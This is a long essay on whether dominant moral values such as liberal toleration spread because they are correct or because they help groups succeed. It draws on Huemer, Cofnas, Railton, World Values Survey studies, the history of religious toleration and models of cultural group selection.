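# Do dominant values spread because they are correct or because they make groups successful?

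## What it means for a value to spread, to succeed and to be correct

Over the past few centuries, moral ideas that most earlier societies would have found strange have become ordinary across much of the world. The philosopher Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, calls these ideas liberal and defines them by three commitments: recognising the moral equality of persons, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. "Liberal" in this sense has little to do with party politics, since politicians of the left and right in most parliaments would endorse all three commitments, at least in public.

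Scholars disagree about why these values spread so widely. Huemer holds that people gradually came to see that they are correct. Others argue that the values helped the groups that held them, which may have become richer, more cohesive or better at war, and so displaced their rivals or attracted imitators. Still others think that wealth and safety change what people want, or that the values spread through differences in who had children and how they raised them. Some of these accounts address different questions, so they compete less directly than they seem to.

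### What a value is and how people acquire one

*10 years’ cultural variation of Croatia from pre to post accession* (2025), following earlier research on national cultures, defines a value as "a broad tendency to prefer certain states of affairs over others". A value is dominant when most people or institutions in a large population hold it or defer to it. For example, most non-democratic governments now defer to democracy by pretending to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago, according to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought's essay on whether people's moral views will converge.

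Most people get their first values from parents and teachers. Few people who condemn slavery reached that view through their own reasoning; they learned it as children. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, says even Huemer grants this. But upbringing mainly explains why a value persists. If parents passed on exactly the values they received, those values would not change, but the values parents want to pass on have shifted. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* (2026) cites survey research in which younger parents, in rich Western countries and in East Asia, put more weight on a child's independence than older generations did.

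Adults also take values from one another. They copy people who seem to be doing well, follow the majority around them, and sometimes change their minds because of an argument. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how arguments change opinion across a society. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty have some influence on nearly everyone, whereas arguments about loyalty, authority and purity influence only some people. An opinion supported mostly by the first kind should therefore become more common over time, even if each person rarely changes their mind. The researchers had about a thousand people in Greece and the United States rate which arguments fit which side of 33 moral issues. The ratings correlated at 0.63 with the direction and speed of change in world opinion.

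Values also spread by force. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US federal government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Within a few generations, compliance under pressure turned into what looks like sincere belief, so no one could detect the pressure by polling Mormons today. Forethought also cites Britain's campaign to make other countries give up the slave trade, the long history of religious conversion by conquest, and the embrace of democracy in Germany and Japan after 1945.

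A value can also spread without anyone changing their mind, for example if its holders have more children or its opponents die. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) describes hierarchical, warlike early farming societies that exterminated or absorbed the more egalitarian foragers they met. Hierarchy spread as a result, perhaps with very little persuasion.

### The liberal trend and its limits

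Huemer assembles the evidence for a long liberal trend. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, but governments abolished slavery over the past two hundred years, and it is now illegal in every country. Medieval courts used torture in investigations, and Europe and most of the world gave it up over about four centuries. Even democracies barred women from voting until change began in earnest around 1920. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards. The European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. The breadth of the list is interesting because a local explanation for one change, such as slavery becoming unprofitable, does not explain the others.

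The people who judge how values have changed were themselves shaped by that change. As Forethought observes, it is trivial that values have moved towards modern values. Judging by a different standard gives a different history. A total utilitarian, who counts every additional happy life as a gain, might regard the shrinking of families as an enormous loss, since the US would now have over a billion people if its fertility had never dropped below four children per woman. Mass incarceration and factory farming are also recent developments.

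The trend also has many exceptions. Hopster lists two world wars, genocide, the persistence of slavery where it is illegal, and countries that have recently weakened their commitment to liberal principles. He thinks selective attention and a Western point of view partly explain why there appears to be a trend. Still, he doesn't dismiss it as a fluke, which seems right given how many separate practices changed in the same direction.

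Recent survey work shows that the convergence is only partial. The World Values Survey has asked national samples the same questions in repeated waves since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, took the 40 value questions that appeared in every wave, scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured the distance between the country averages. Across 76 countries and 406,185 respondents, that distance grew on 27 of the 40 questions, and most on those about tolerance and personal freedom. It rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Average opinion became more permissive in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed roughly the same in Asia and Africa.

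Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, reports that variation between countries across 40 survey questions rose by 28% overall. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Variation also increased among the 18 countries that joined at least five waves of the survey, so changes in which countries took part do not explain the result. Most of the widening came in the earlier waves, and it has since slowed. Neighbouring countries have grown more alike, and Talhelm notes that birth rates fall and divorce rises in nearly all modernising countries.

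This divergence is compatible with the finding by Strimling and colleagues that opinion is changing in broadly the same direction across societies, because countries that move the same way at different speeds can drift apart. Their study drew partly on the same surveys and covered 94 societies. They randomly split the societies into two halves 300 times and compared how opinion had changed in each half across 33 issues. The correlations between the halves ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. Figures from Jackson and Medvedev show how a gap can widen despite this shared direction. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Hong Kong may be following the same path some decades behind, or it may settle at a different level; twenty years of data are not enough to tell. It is harder to describe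 Pakistan as merely delayed, because attachment to obedience has grown there.

The shared direction is not liberal on every issue. Strimling and colleagues found that support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, though their theory had predicted a rise, and that slightly more people were willing to justify parents beating their children. Acceptance of adultery and lying also fell, so the shift is not simply towards permissiveness. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about ordinary conduct in places such as offices and parks. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, norms had loosened overall but tightened against the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

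The surveys and the historical record also cover different things. Huemer's list consists largely of laws and institutions, and laws on slavery have fully converged. The surveys start in 1981 and deal heavily with sex, family and authority, where countries still differ widely. An adequate explanation has to account for both, including the places where opinion did not change or reversed.

### Four questions about religious toleration

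People who ask why a value won may want to know what caused it to spread, whether that cause had anything to do with the value being true, whether the outcome was good, or whether the trend will last. Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. Religious toleration is a useful test case because historians have studied it closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) defines toleration as putting up with beliefs or practices that one considers wrong but not so wrong that they should be prohibited.

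Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity*, attribute the spread of religious toleration in Europe to a change in the position of rulers. The usual explanation credits John Locke, Baruch Spinoza and Pierre Bayle, who argued for toleration in the late seventeenth century. But the Roman senator Symmachus had defended religious pluralism in the fourth century, and Paulus Vladimiri had told the Council of Constance in the 1410s that Christian and pagan nations could live in peace, and neither convinced his contemporaries. On Johnson and Koyama's account, medieval rulers were weak and relied on the church for legitimacy, so they governed through "identity rules", laws that treated people differently according to their religion. In Frankfurt around 1600, Jews had to wear a yellow ring and live in a single street twelve feet wide, which they could not leave at night,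 on Sundays or on Christian holidays, though they had a measure of self-government. Rulers who wanted more tax revenue found such arrangements a nuisance and replaced them with general rules for everyone.

Johnson and Koyama use past temperatures as a stand-in for bad harvests, and estimate that a persecution of Jews would have been 50% less likely without a fall in temperature. This suggests that intolerance followed hardship as well as doctrine. Eicholz, in Cato Unbound's *Realizing Religious Liberty* (2019), replies that the growth of the state restates the puzzle, and that the real cause was competition among princes, prelates and cities. Dates alone will not settle the question, since Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* and England's Toleration Act both belong to 1689, as Forst (2017) notes in *Toleration and Democracy*. The failure of Symmachus shows only that good arguments were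 not enough by themselves. They may still have been necessary, and Johnson and Koyama accept that ideas and institutions reinforced each other in the final stage.

Whether the cause of a value's spread tracks the truth is a separate, philosophical question. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. For a realist, burning heretics was wrong even in a town where everybody approved. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths, or deny that anyone could know them. Hopster takes this broad definition from Huemer, and it includes constructivists, who think moral truths exist but depend on human minds. An anti-realist can condemn the burning of heretics as fiercely as a realist, but they disagree about whether its wrongness is independent of what people think and, if so, whether anyone could know it.

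A process is truth-tracking if it produces a belief because the belief is true, or reliably when it is true. Eyesight in good light tracks the truth about where the furniture is, but a hypnotist's suggestion does not. One way to test for truth-tracking is to ask whether people would still hold the belief if it were false. Cofnas avoids that test because many philosophers think basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, and if they are right, it is unclear what "if it were false" would mean. He asks instead whether one can fully explain the belief without assuming that it is true. If so, the belief's popularity is no special evidence that it is true.

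If toleration spread because rulers wanted revenue, we can explain its spread without mentioning whether persecution is wrong. Rulers were responding to what filled the treasury, which seems to be a different fact. Strimling and colleagues' theory instead involves persuasion by argument, which looks more promising for the realist because arguments are supposed to lead to the truth. But the theory requires only that some arguments appeal to more people than others, so it would predict the same shift in opinion even if the popular arguments were bad.

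A change made out of self-interest can still have excellent effects. In 1782 the Habsburg emperor Joseph II, who was trying to centralise and standardise his territories, issued an edict that gave Jews civic rights and ended distinctive dress and a special tax, but also made them attend secular schools and learn German. Later measures reduced the authority of rabbinical courts and forced Jews to adopt family names. Johnson and Koyama call the reforms a serious invasion into Jewish lives, and add that the powerful modern state made both religious freedom and Nazi Germany possible. Whether the result was good also depends on which kind of toleration spread. *Between Domination and Justice* distinguishes toleration as a permission, which a ruler grants to second-class subjects and can take back, from toleration as mutual respect among citizens. Goethe complained that being tolerated in the permission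 sense was an insult. Someone could welcome the end of the Frankfurt ghetto and still think that Joseph's toleration fell well short.

Recent figures are fairly discouraging on the last question, whether toleration will continue to spread. Pew Research Center's *More Countries Had Elevated Levels of Social Hostilities Involving Religion in 2023*, published in 2026, scores 198 countries and territories from 0 to 10 on how far governments restrict religion. The median score rose from 1.8 in 2007 to 3.0 in 2023, level with the two previous years and the highest since the study began. Restrictions were high or very high in 58 countries, up from 40 in 2007. Hostility between private citizens has not risen as steadily. The restrictions score measures what officials do, so it can rise in a country whose people are as tolerant as before. Still, if rulers once tolerated minorities because it benefited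 them, they have reason to stop when it no longer does. A public that has come to see persecution as wrong should be harder to turn against minorities, although people have abandoned firmer convictions out of fear.

### Why a value can be both correct and successful

A value can spread both because it is correct and because it makes groups successful, so evidence for one explanation only sometimes counts against the other. An accurate sea chart, for example, may replace its competitors because its accuracy helps ships reach their destinations. But a navy might also impose a chart on sailors who never checked it. It could do this with an accurate chart or an inaccurate one, so the chart's popularity would not be evidence of its accuracy.

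A value can be correct and also spread because it makes groups successful. Johnson and Koyama find that tolerating a Jewish community made a city grow faster, at least from 1600 onwards, after trying to allow for the possibility that Jews moved to cities that were already growing. Even if toleration spread because it was profitable, persecution was wrong, on most views, partly because it impoverished and killed people and kept them from dealing freely with their neighbours. If so, the facts that made tolerant cities prosper overlap with the facts that made toleration right, and a town council that cared only about trade would have been responding, without knowing it, to some of the morally relevant considerations. An anti-realist can accept all of this without adding that the rightness exists independently of human attitudes.

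This is why Cofnas does not claim to have refuted moral realism, even though he explains the liberal trend without appealing to moral truth. He argues that both views can accommodate convergence on liberal values, so convergence alone supports neither. To tell them apart, one would want cases in which moral insight conflicted with the interests of the powerful. Toleration after 1600 is a poor case because the tolerant cities were also the ones that grew.

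## The case that values spread because people come to see that they are correct

People usually think they have reasons for their moral views. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, writing in Nautilus, considers the belief that it is wrong to deny girls the education that boys receive. Someone who holds it might say that gender has nothing to do with the ability to learn, that girls benefit from education as boys do, and that withholding it does serious harm. A description of her upbringing and evolved emotions leaves these reasons out. If the reasons are good and she holds the belief because she understands them, its truth helps explain why she holds it. FitzPatrick argues only that science has not ruled out moral truths, and he does not try to prove that they exist.

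Realists about the liberal trend apply the same idea to whole societies. They think slavery, torture and religious persecution lost support largely because more people came to understand what was wrong with them.

### Huemer's inference from the liberal trend

Anti-realists often cite moral disagreement between cultures as evidence that there is no moral truth. Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* replies by comparing morality with science. One ancient Egyptian account made the Earth the child of Sky and Moisture, and medieval doctors blamed disease on an imbalance of four bodily fluids. Nobody concludes from these errors that there are no facts in geology or medicine. Societies began with many different errors in these fields and slowly converged once they met better theories and the evidence for them. Huemer thinks moral views have developed in the same way.

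His argument is an inference to the best explanation. He compares possible explanations for the long liberal trend and accepts the one that accounts for it best.

Huemer first considers whether genes could explain the spread of liberal values. If these values had always helped people reproduce, humans should have evolved them long before recorded history. If they never did, natural selection might explain why most past societies were illiberal, but not why modern ones are liberal. Huemer welcomes that result, since it gives people a reason to distrust the older views. If liberal values began to help people reproduce only recently, the change came much too fast for natural selection to explain it. The United States ended legal segregation in the 1960s, but no gene for racism disappeared from the population in that decade, and there is no reason to think that segregationists had too few children.

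The same genes might instead make people illiberal in hardship and liberal in comfort. Huemer answers that the aristocrats of the past were comfortable and did much of the oppressing. He adds that people could not have evolved to respond to life in a rich society, because such societies are recent. Neither reply settles the matter. A medieval duke was rich but still exposed to war and plague, and people could respond to security in new ways without having evolved specifically to do so.

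Huemer concludes that liberal values spread because they are correct and people gradually discover what is correct. The changes he wants to explain, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the end of torture, share a moral idea, equal respect for persons. Culture can change fast enough to produce them, but saying that the culture changed doesn't explain why it did. Random drift seems unlikely to Huemer because the changes fit together, kept the same direction for centuries and reached nearly every society. Local explanations cover too few cases. For example, Abraham Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation partly to help the Union win a war, which helps explain why American slaves became free but not why every other country also abolished slavery. An economic explanation of abolition would still leave votes for women and the end of torture unexplained, and Huemer finds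 it too much of a coincidence that separate causes produced all these changes within the same few centuries.

The strength of this kind of argument depends on which rival explanations it considers, and Huemer claims support for his view only until someone offers a better one. Cofnas believes he has one, in which self-interest and empathy explain the convergence on every issue at once. The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), denies that there is any convergence for realists to explain. He believes in moral progress, but he thinks people in all cultures and periods have agreed on basic values. He may be right about fairness or courage, but his claim is harder to accept about slavery, since Aristotle and a modern court disagree about whether one may hunt people and own them.

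The surveys that show countries moving apart on tolerance and personal freedom since 1981 seem to be a bigger problem for Huemer. He expects convergence to take centuries or even millennia, so forty years of divergence do not refute him, but such a long timescale also makes his prediction hard to test. David Brink, another realist whom Cofnas quotes, expects convergence to be imperfect because many moral disputes depend on complicated factual questions that people have not settled.

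### How people could discover moral truths

Huemer is a rationalist intuitionist, meaning he thinks people grasp some moral truths by thinking about them, much as they grasp truths of mathematics. But he does not think they do it often or well. In his view, perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs amount to knowledge, and genes, emotions and culture shape the rest.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. In 2011, in a passage Cofnas quotes, he wrote that evolution had distorted humanity's earliest moral beliefs, and that as people overcome the distortions, "true moral beliefs are becoming more and more widely held". This would explain why values have changed in a consistent direction. One would expect evolution and competition between groups to make people favour their own tribe, admire conquest and punish unfaithful wives. Liberal values mostly oppose these biases,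 which makes them look more like the result of reflection. Huemer points out, for example, that adultery is now grounds for divorce but was grounds for execution under traditional Jewish, Christian and Islamic doctrine. However, a belief that opposes one bias may come from another, and slaves did not need to overcome a bias to oppose slavery.

Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) argues that reasoning can lead people to care about those far outside their own group. Humans evolved to care about relatives and to cooperate with neighbours. Living together, they had to justify their conduct to one another with reasons that others could accept, and such reasons cannot treat the speaker's own interests as special. Once people are used to reasoning like this within the tribe, they find it hard to justify excluding outsiders. Concern spreads from the family to the tribe, the nation, all of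 humanity and eventually animals. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on it may end up further along than he intended. Arithmetic developed in a similar way, as people who learned to count for practical purposes ended up with theorems that had no practical use.

Consistency alone does not tell people which of their views to change. A slaveholder who admits that slaves and poor free labourers are alike could free the slaves, or he could decide that the labourers should be slaves too. Singer's argument therefore works only if people see that one of these conclusions is better. Cofnas reads him as holding that people use reason to perceive moral truth.

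Huemer explains how such insights might spread through a society. People differ in how biased they are and in how well they judge moral questions, so at any time a few will notice some of their society's errors. They rarely see far beyond the norms they grew up with, but they don't need to, because later reformers can build on their progress. A medieval European could more easily imagine reserving execution for terrible crimes than abolishing it. John Locke argued that the state should tolerate other religions but not atheists, because he thought an atheist's oath was worthless. Later reformers could then extend that toleration to atheists.

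Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are less biased than their opponents and so argue better, and because they are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders. But such status would help a bad idea just as much; eugenics, for example, was also popular with professors. Huemer's account therefore depends mainly on the claim that reformers reason better.

*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) reviews the case for thinking that moral reasoning causes moral progress and concludes that no one yet knows whether it does. The paper concentrates on a theory by the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who hold that people improve their moral views by noticing that they treat similar cases differently. The experiments they cite use trolley problems. In one, participants judged two ways of saving five people, one by pushing someone to his death and the other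 by an action that kills one person as a side effect. Those who read the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two actions alike, perhaps because they were trying to be consistent. But the order moved the average rating of the side-effect case by only half a point on a seven-point scale, which is a much smaller change than changing one's mind about slavery, and psychologists have other explanations for the shift.

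The survey research by Strimling and colleagues is somewhat more encouraging, since opinion tended to move towards positions whose supporting arguments appeal to nearly everyone. Huemer can also avoid much of the criticism, because *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* addresses theories in which reasoning directly changes many minds. His account needs only a few good reasoners, and other people can follow out of respect for them, under legal pressure or through conformity.

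But most people picked up liberal values from those who saw that they were correct, rather than seeing it for themselves. Huemer replies that most people know the age of the Earth in the same way. He believes it is about 4.5 billion years old and admits he couldn't say how anyone calculated it, but he still knows it because his society has a reliable way of finding out. Likewise, someone whose parents taught her that slavery is wrong can know this, provided her culture reached that view by a reliable process. This seems right, but it is much harder to show that moral reformers' method was reliable, because they have nothing like geologists' ability to check one dating method against another.

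### How injustice could help to end slavery

Huemer says that slavery ended because it was unjust, though he accepts that injustice has no causal power. He argues that people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so if slavery is seriously unjust, people will probably come to think so, and they tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust. On this account, the injustice makes abolition predictable without causing it. He adds that people know mathematical truths even though numbers do not cause anything. His explanation depends on the premise that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, which an anti-realist will deny.

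Moral naturalists avoid this problem by holding that moral facts are facts about people's lives, such as whether an institution meets their needs, and these facts have effects. The best-known application to slavery is the political philosopher Joshua Cohen's *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997). Blake (2012), reviewing *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, summarises Cohen as arguing that slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the slaves' "material well-being, autonomy, and dignity". On this account, the same conflict made slavery difficult to maintain. Slaves cared about these things and resisted, which was costly for their owners, and the conflict also led other people to oppose slavery on moral grounds.

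The historian David Brion Davis saw a related weakness in slavery, according to The Point. Aristotle thought of a slave as something like a tool or a domestic animal, but no slave system ever turned people into mere property. Masters had to deal with human beings who had purposes of their own, and this contradiction eventually led to organised opposition.

The philosopher Peter Railton had already given a more general account in *Moral Realism* (1986). He begins with a roof that collapses under snow. Saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker is a good explanation of the collapse, even though it contains the word "ought", because a roof that can't hold up the snow will fall. Railton thinks societies also have a standard to meet. In his view, a social arrangement is morally right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they were fully informed and gave equal weight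 to the interests of everyone affected.

A society that neglects some group's interests falls short of this standard and risks unrest. Members of the group may become alienated, lose morale or stop respecting authority while everyone still believes the society is just, and only later conclude that it is unjust. They and their allies then press for better treatment. Railton's examples include revolts against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining. The participants need not be progressive. Long-suffering groups often rebel only when someone threatens a customary right, and they may want nothing more than to restore it.

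Railton does not think this pressure always succeeds. A neglected group may be too scattered to organise or too frightened to try, or its upbringing may have taught it not to want what it needs. He expects at most an uneven long-run trend towards including groups that can mobilise to some degree, and in some circumstances he expects the opposite. Plantation slavery in the Americas, for example, began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. His account still helps explain why some norms came earlier than others. Nearly everyone can hurt or rob nearly everyone else, so nearly everyone gains from rules against assault and theft, and societies adopted such rules early. Slavery, caste and the subordination of women, which involve large differences in power, lasted much longer.

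In *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, Luco (2019) defends a more recent version. He identifies moral facts with facts about what impartially promotes well-being in a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone ends up worse off if each person pursues their own advantage. He argues that these facts plausibly caused some progressive social changes.

If the naturalists are right, a value's correctness can cause the success of the groups that hold it. A society that respects everyone's interests gives fewer people a reason to rebel, needs less repression and wastes less talent. It may then prosper partly because its values are correct. But Railton notes that oppression can make a society either less productive, by failing to develop people's abilities, or more productive, by extracting more labour at lower cost. Which effect is larger depends on the economy, so correct values would not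 make every society more prosperous.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter objects in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* that no one has shown that the best explanation of events needs moral facts. One could tell Cohen's story without mentioning injustice, by saying that slaves suffered, resisted and found allies. A naturalist will reply that the injustice consists in frustrating people's basic interests in this way, so the story already includes it. That reply works only for someone who accepts the naturalist's account of injustice, and Huemer, for one, does not.

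Blake's more practical doubt is that injustice often survives. He considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, yet many people who lose from it vote to keep it. He also points out that after federal troops left the American South, the Jim Crow system of segregation brought back much of what had made slavery repugnant. Huemer counts the abolition of slavery as a single victory, but many former slaves' lives changed less than the law did.

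### What the realist view predicts

Other theories can also explain convergence, so realists need predictions that rival theories would not make as readily. If people are responding to moral truth, their concern should extend to those who can neither threaten nor reward them. Animals are the clearest case because they cannot protest, yet people throughout the world have become more concerned about their welfare, as the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell observe in a passage that Cofnas cites. Singer's theory predicts this, but Railton's mechanism of pressure from below does not. Railton accepts that children and future generations cannot mobilise either, and suggests that people come to include others in their own interests, much as they already care about their future selves. The evidence from animals is mixed, because factory farming spread during the same period. Empathy could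 also produce the concern even if people were not responding to moral truth.

Realists should also expect argument to lead change, with critics appearing while a practice is still profitable. The early history of abolition fits this fairly well. As The New York Review of Books recounts, racial slavery was legal and thriving from Canada to Argentina in 1776, and the transatlantic slave trade had not yet reached its peak. Yet Philadelphia Quakers had founded the first antislavery society in 1775, and Vermont outlawed slavery in its 1777 constitution. However, Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so only in 1888, and good arguments for other reforms had failed for centuries. Hermann, in *The dynamics of moral progress*, argues that changes in belief are closely bound up with changes in institutions and social practices. Huemer's reformers could have appeared in any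 century, so he needs something like Hermann's account to explain why the trend sped up so much in the last two.

Finally, people who understand that a practice is wrong should sometimes give it up even when they could keep it and benefit from it. Huemer offers the end of the British Empire as an example. He says that Genghis Khan would have executed a Gandhi, whereas the British had the power to stay but gave way because they had a conscience. This is doubtful, since Britain was deeply in debt after the Second World War and fought hard to hold some of its colonies. Britain's long and expensive campaign against the slave trade is a better candidate. Even there, the expense would show only that people were sincere, and people have also made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

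## The case that values spread because they make groups succeed

Huemer is right that saying the culture changed does little to explain the liberal trend. But culture may change in a particular direction for reasons unrelated to moral insight. According to the theory of cultural group selection, groups live by different norms, and the norms that help a group grow, win wars or attract imitators and migrants become more common.

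Charles Darwin thought a high standard of morality gives people little advantage over others in their own tribe, but that a tribe rich in "patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage, and sympathy" would defeat most other tribes. He seems to have missed that competition can favour the more moral tribes only if tribes stay different from one another, even though people keep moving and marrying between them. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) point this out in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*.

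### Why group selection on genes is usually weak

Suppose a gene makes people help everyone in their group, at some disadvantage to themselves. Groups with many helpers do better than groups with few, but within any one group, the people who accept help and give none do best. The gene spreads only if the advantage of groups with many helpers outweighs the disadvantage of helpers within each group.

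Migration usually prevents this. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, imagines two groups of equal size, one made up entirely of altruists and the other entirely of egoists. At first altruism can only gain, because the altruists have no egoists among them. But if the groups exchange 5% of their members every generation, the gap between their shares of altruists shrinks by a tenth each time. After ten generations the groups are about 67% and 33% altruist, and after about forty nearly all the variation lies within the groups. In reality the gap would shrink faster, because egoists who join the altruist group do better than the altruists around them.

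Henrich separates the two effects with an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s:

w̄Δx̄ = Cov(wⱼ, xⱼ) + E(wⱼΔxⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the share of cooperators in group j, and wⱼ is the group's size in the next period divided by its size now. A bar marks the average over the whole population, and Δ marks a change. The first term on the right, a covariance, is positive when groups with a larger share of cooperators grow faster. The second term is the average change in the share of cooperators inside the groups, with fast-growing groups counting for more.

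Cooperation can become more common overall even while it becomes rarer within every group. Suppose 80% of the people in one group of 100 cooperate and 20% in another group of 100 do, so that half of all the people cooperate. The share of cooperators then falls by 5 percentage points in each group, to 75% and 15%, while the first group grows to 150 people and the second shrinks to 50. Cooperators now number 120 out of 200, or 60%. The between-group term is (1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2)/2 − 0.5 = +0.15, and the within-group term is −0.05.

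If the groups instead start at 55% and 45%, with everything else the same, the between-group term falls to +0.025. That is less than the 0.05 lost within the groups, so cooperation declines from 50% to 47.5%. Even this overstates the between-group effect, because two such similar groups would be unlikely to grow at such different rates. If growth depends on cooperation only as strongly as it did in the first example, the groups end up with about 108 and 92 people, and the between-group term is only 0.004. On that assumption, the groups would have to start about 35 percentage points apart for cooperation not to decline.

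The equation is only an accounting method, so it cannot show that real groups compete. Henrich also applies it to pairs of people who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A player who follows the strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. This player never outscores the partner, and loses to one who always cheats. But two tit-for-tat players together earn more than two cheats, and their advantage grows with every round. In Henrich's example, this advantage outweighs the losses within pairs once the game lasts more than two rounds. The equation therefore counts even ordinary reciprocity as selection between groups, if a pair is treated as a group.

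### How groups keep different norms

Migrants bring their genes with them, but they can give up their old norms and adopt the practices of the group they join. If they do, cultural differences between groups can survive a great deal of migration. According to *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, this is the main premise of the theory, although the evidence for it was mostly indirect until recently.

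The simplest reason for groups to stay different is that people often do best by doing what those around them do. Henrich imagines one early human group that communicates by gesture and another that communicates by speech. Both arrangements are stable, because anyone who switched to the other group's method would not be understood. But speech works in the dark and leaves the hands free, so the speaking group may do better and eventually replace the other. In this case, competition between groups selects among arrangements that individual self-interest already supports, so it does not have to overcome self-interest.

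Cooperation can also vary between neighbouring societies in ways that differences in environment do not seem to explain. Henrich describes societies in similar surroundings where people in one may cooperate in fishing and house-building but not in war, while people in the next cooperate in fishing and war but build their houses alone.

Conformity can keep such differences in place. Conformists, in the technical sense, are disproportionately likely to copy the majority. If three of the four people they observe follow a norm, they have a more than 75% chance of adopting it. Immigrants and their children then tend to take up the common practice, even if it leaves them somewhat worse off. Henrich cites experiments in which people relied more on imitation as a task became harder and more money was at stake, whether or not others would know what they did.

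Punishment can also discourage people from breaking a norm. But punishing takes effort and invites revenge, so people are tempted to cooperate but leave the punishing to others. When nearly everyone follows a norm, punishers rarely have to act, so their disadvantage is small. As Boyd and colleagues explain, even a weak tendency to copy the majority can then keep punishment common, which in turn keeps cooperation common.

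Reputation directs help away from people who have behaved badly. On its own, it seems to support cooperation only where people can keep track of one another. In a model that Henrich cites, cooperative strategies averaged 90% in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. In a large society, reputation probably needs support from punishment or conformity.

People can come to value a norm they first obeyed out of fear or habit. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* cites evidence that children first learn norms in particular situations and later find it rewarding to comply with them. People with this "norm psychology" treat following the norm as a goal in itself, and would sincerely deny that they hold their values because their group once prospered.

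These mechanisms can stabilise bad norms as well as good ones. Boyd and colleagues think the possibilities range from "ruthless spite to prosocial cooperation", and they need competition between groups to explain why cooperation is so common. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* disputes this. Models in which punishment can stabilise any behaviour assume that people also punish those who fail to punish, which the paper considers doubtful. It argues that modest punishment can produce much cooperation without selection between groups. If this is right, competition between groups has less to explain. However, conformity and the need to coordinate can also produce several stable norms, and neither depends on people punishing those who fail to punish.

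Researchers also dispute how quickly people learn. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people with two possible norms, each of which gave higher payoffs once most of the group followed it. Half the groups started with each norm. People repeatedly compared their own payoff with someone else's and tended to switch norms if the other person was doing better. In 2% of cases, that person came from another group. When people responded weakly to the comparison, mixing reduced the differences until only about a fifth of the variation was between groups. When they responded strongly, about four fifths of the variation was between groups, and very large groups stayed just as distinct.

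The biologists Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, with several colleagues, concluded that culture can make altruism harder to evolve. Some of their models assume that people change their behaviour more slowly than ideas travel between groups, and one assumes that groups mix completely every generation. Boyd and colleagues reply that a new norm can take over a society in less than a generation, and that peoples living a few kilometres apart can have mutually unintelligible languages and strikingly different moral systems. This is a good reply for tribal societies, but it is less convincing for a modern country, where people disagree about tolerance or sexual freedom with their own neighbours and relatives.

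### Defeat, imitation and migration

A norm has to become common in one group before it can spread to others, and this may happen by accident. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a lakeside village where low-status men who could not become hunters or warriors form a small fishing cooperative. The weather changes, fish become the main source of protein, and the fishermen gain prestige. Other villagers copy them because they fish well, and pick up their habit of cooperating too.

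*Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges* lists three ways such a norm can then spread: some groups outlast or replace others, groups copy successful groups, and people move to successful groups.

Replacement is slow and usually the most violent of these. Boyd and colleagues simulated 50 groups of 1,000 people, only one of which began with a norm that helps groups survive. A group in which nobody followed the norm had a 1.5% chance of dying out each year, which gave extinction rates roughly like those of known tribal societies. When a group died out, people from a surviving group resettled its land. The norm took about 500 simulated years to spread through most of the population.

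A group can disappear even though most of its members survive. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, describe wars between clans in highland New Guinea in which the losers fled and joined other groups. They also discuss the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. The Nuer's customs for bridewealth, the payment from a groom's family to the bride's, let them maintain larger tribes and so field larger forces. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka territory and absorbed many Dinka lineages. Cultural selection can work in this way if the defeated give up their old customs, but genetic group selection cannot, because the defeated bring their genes into the winning group.

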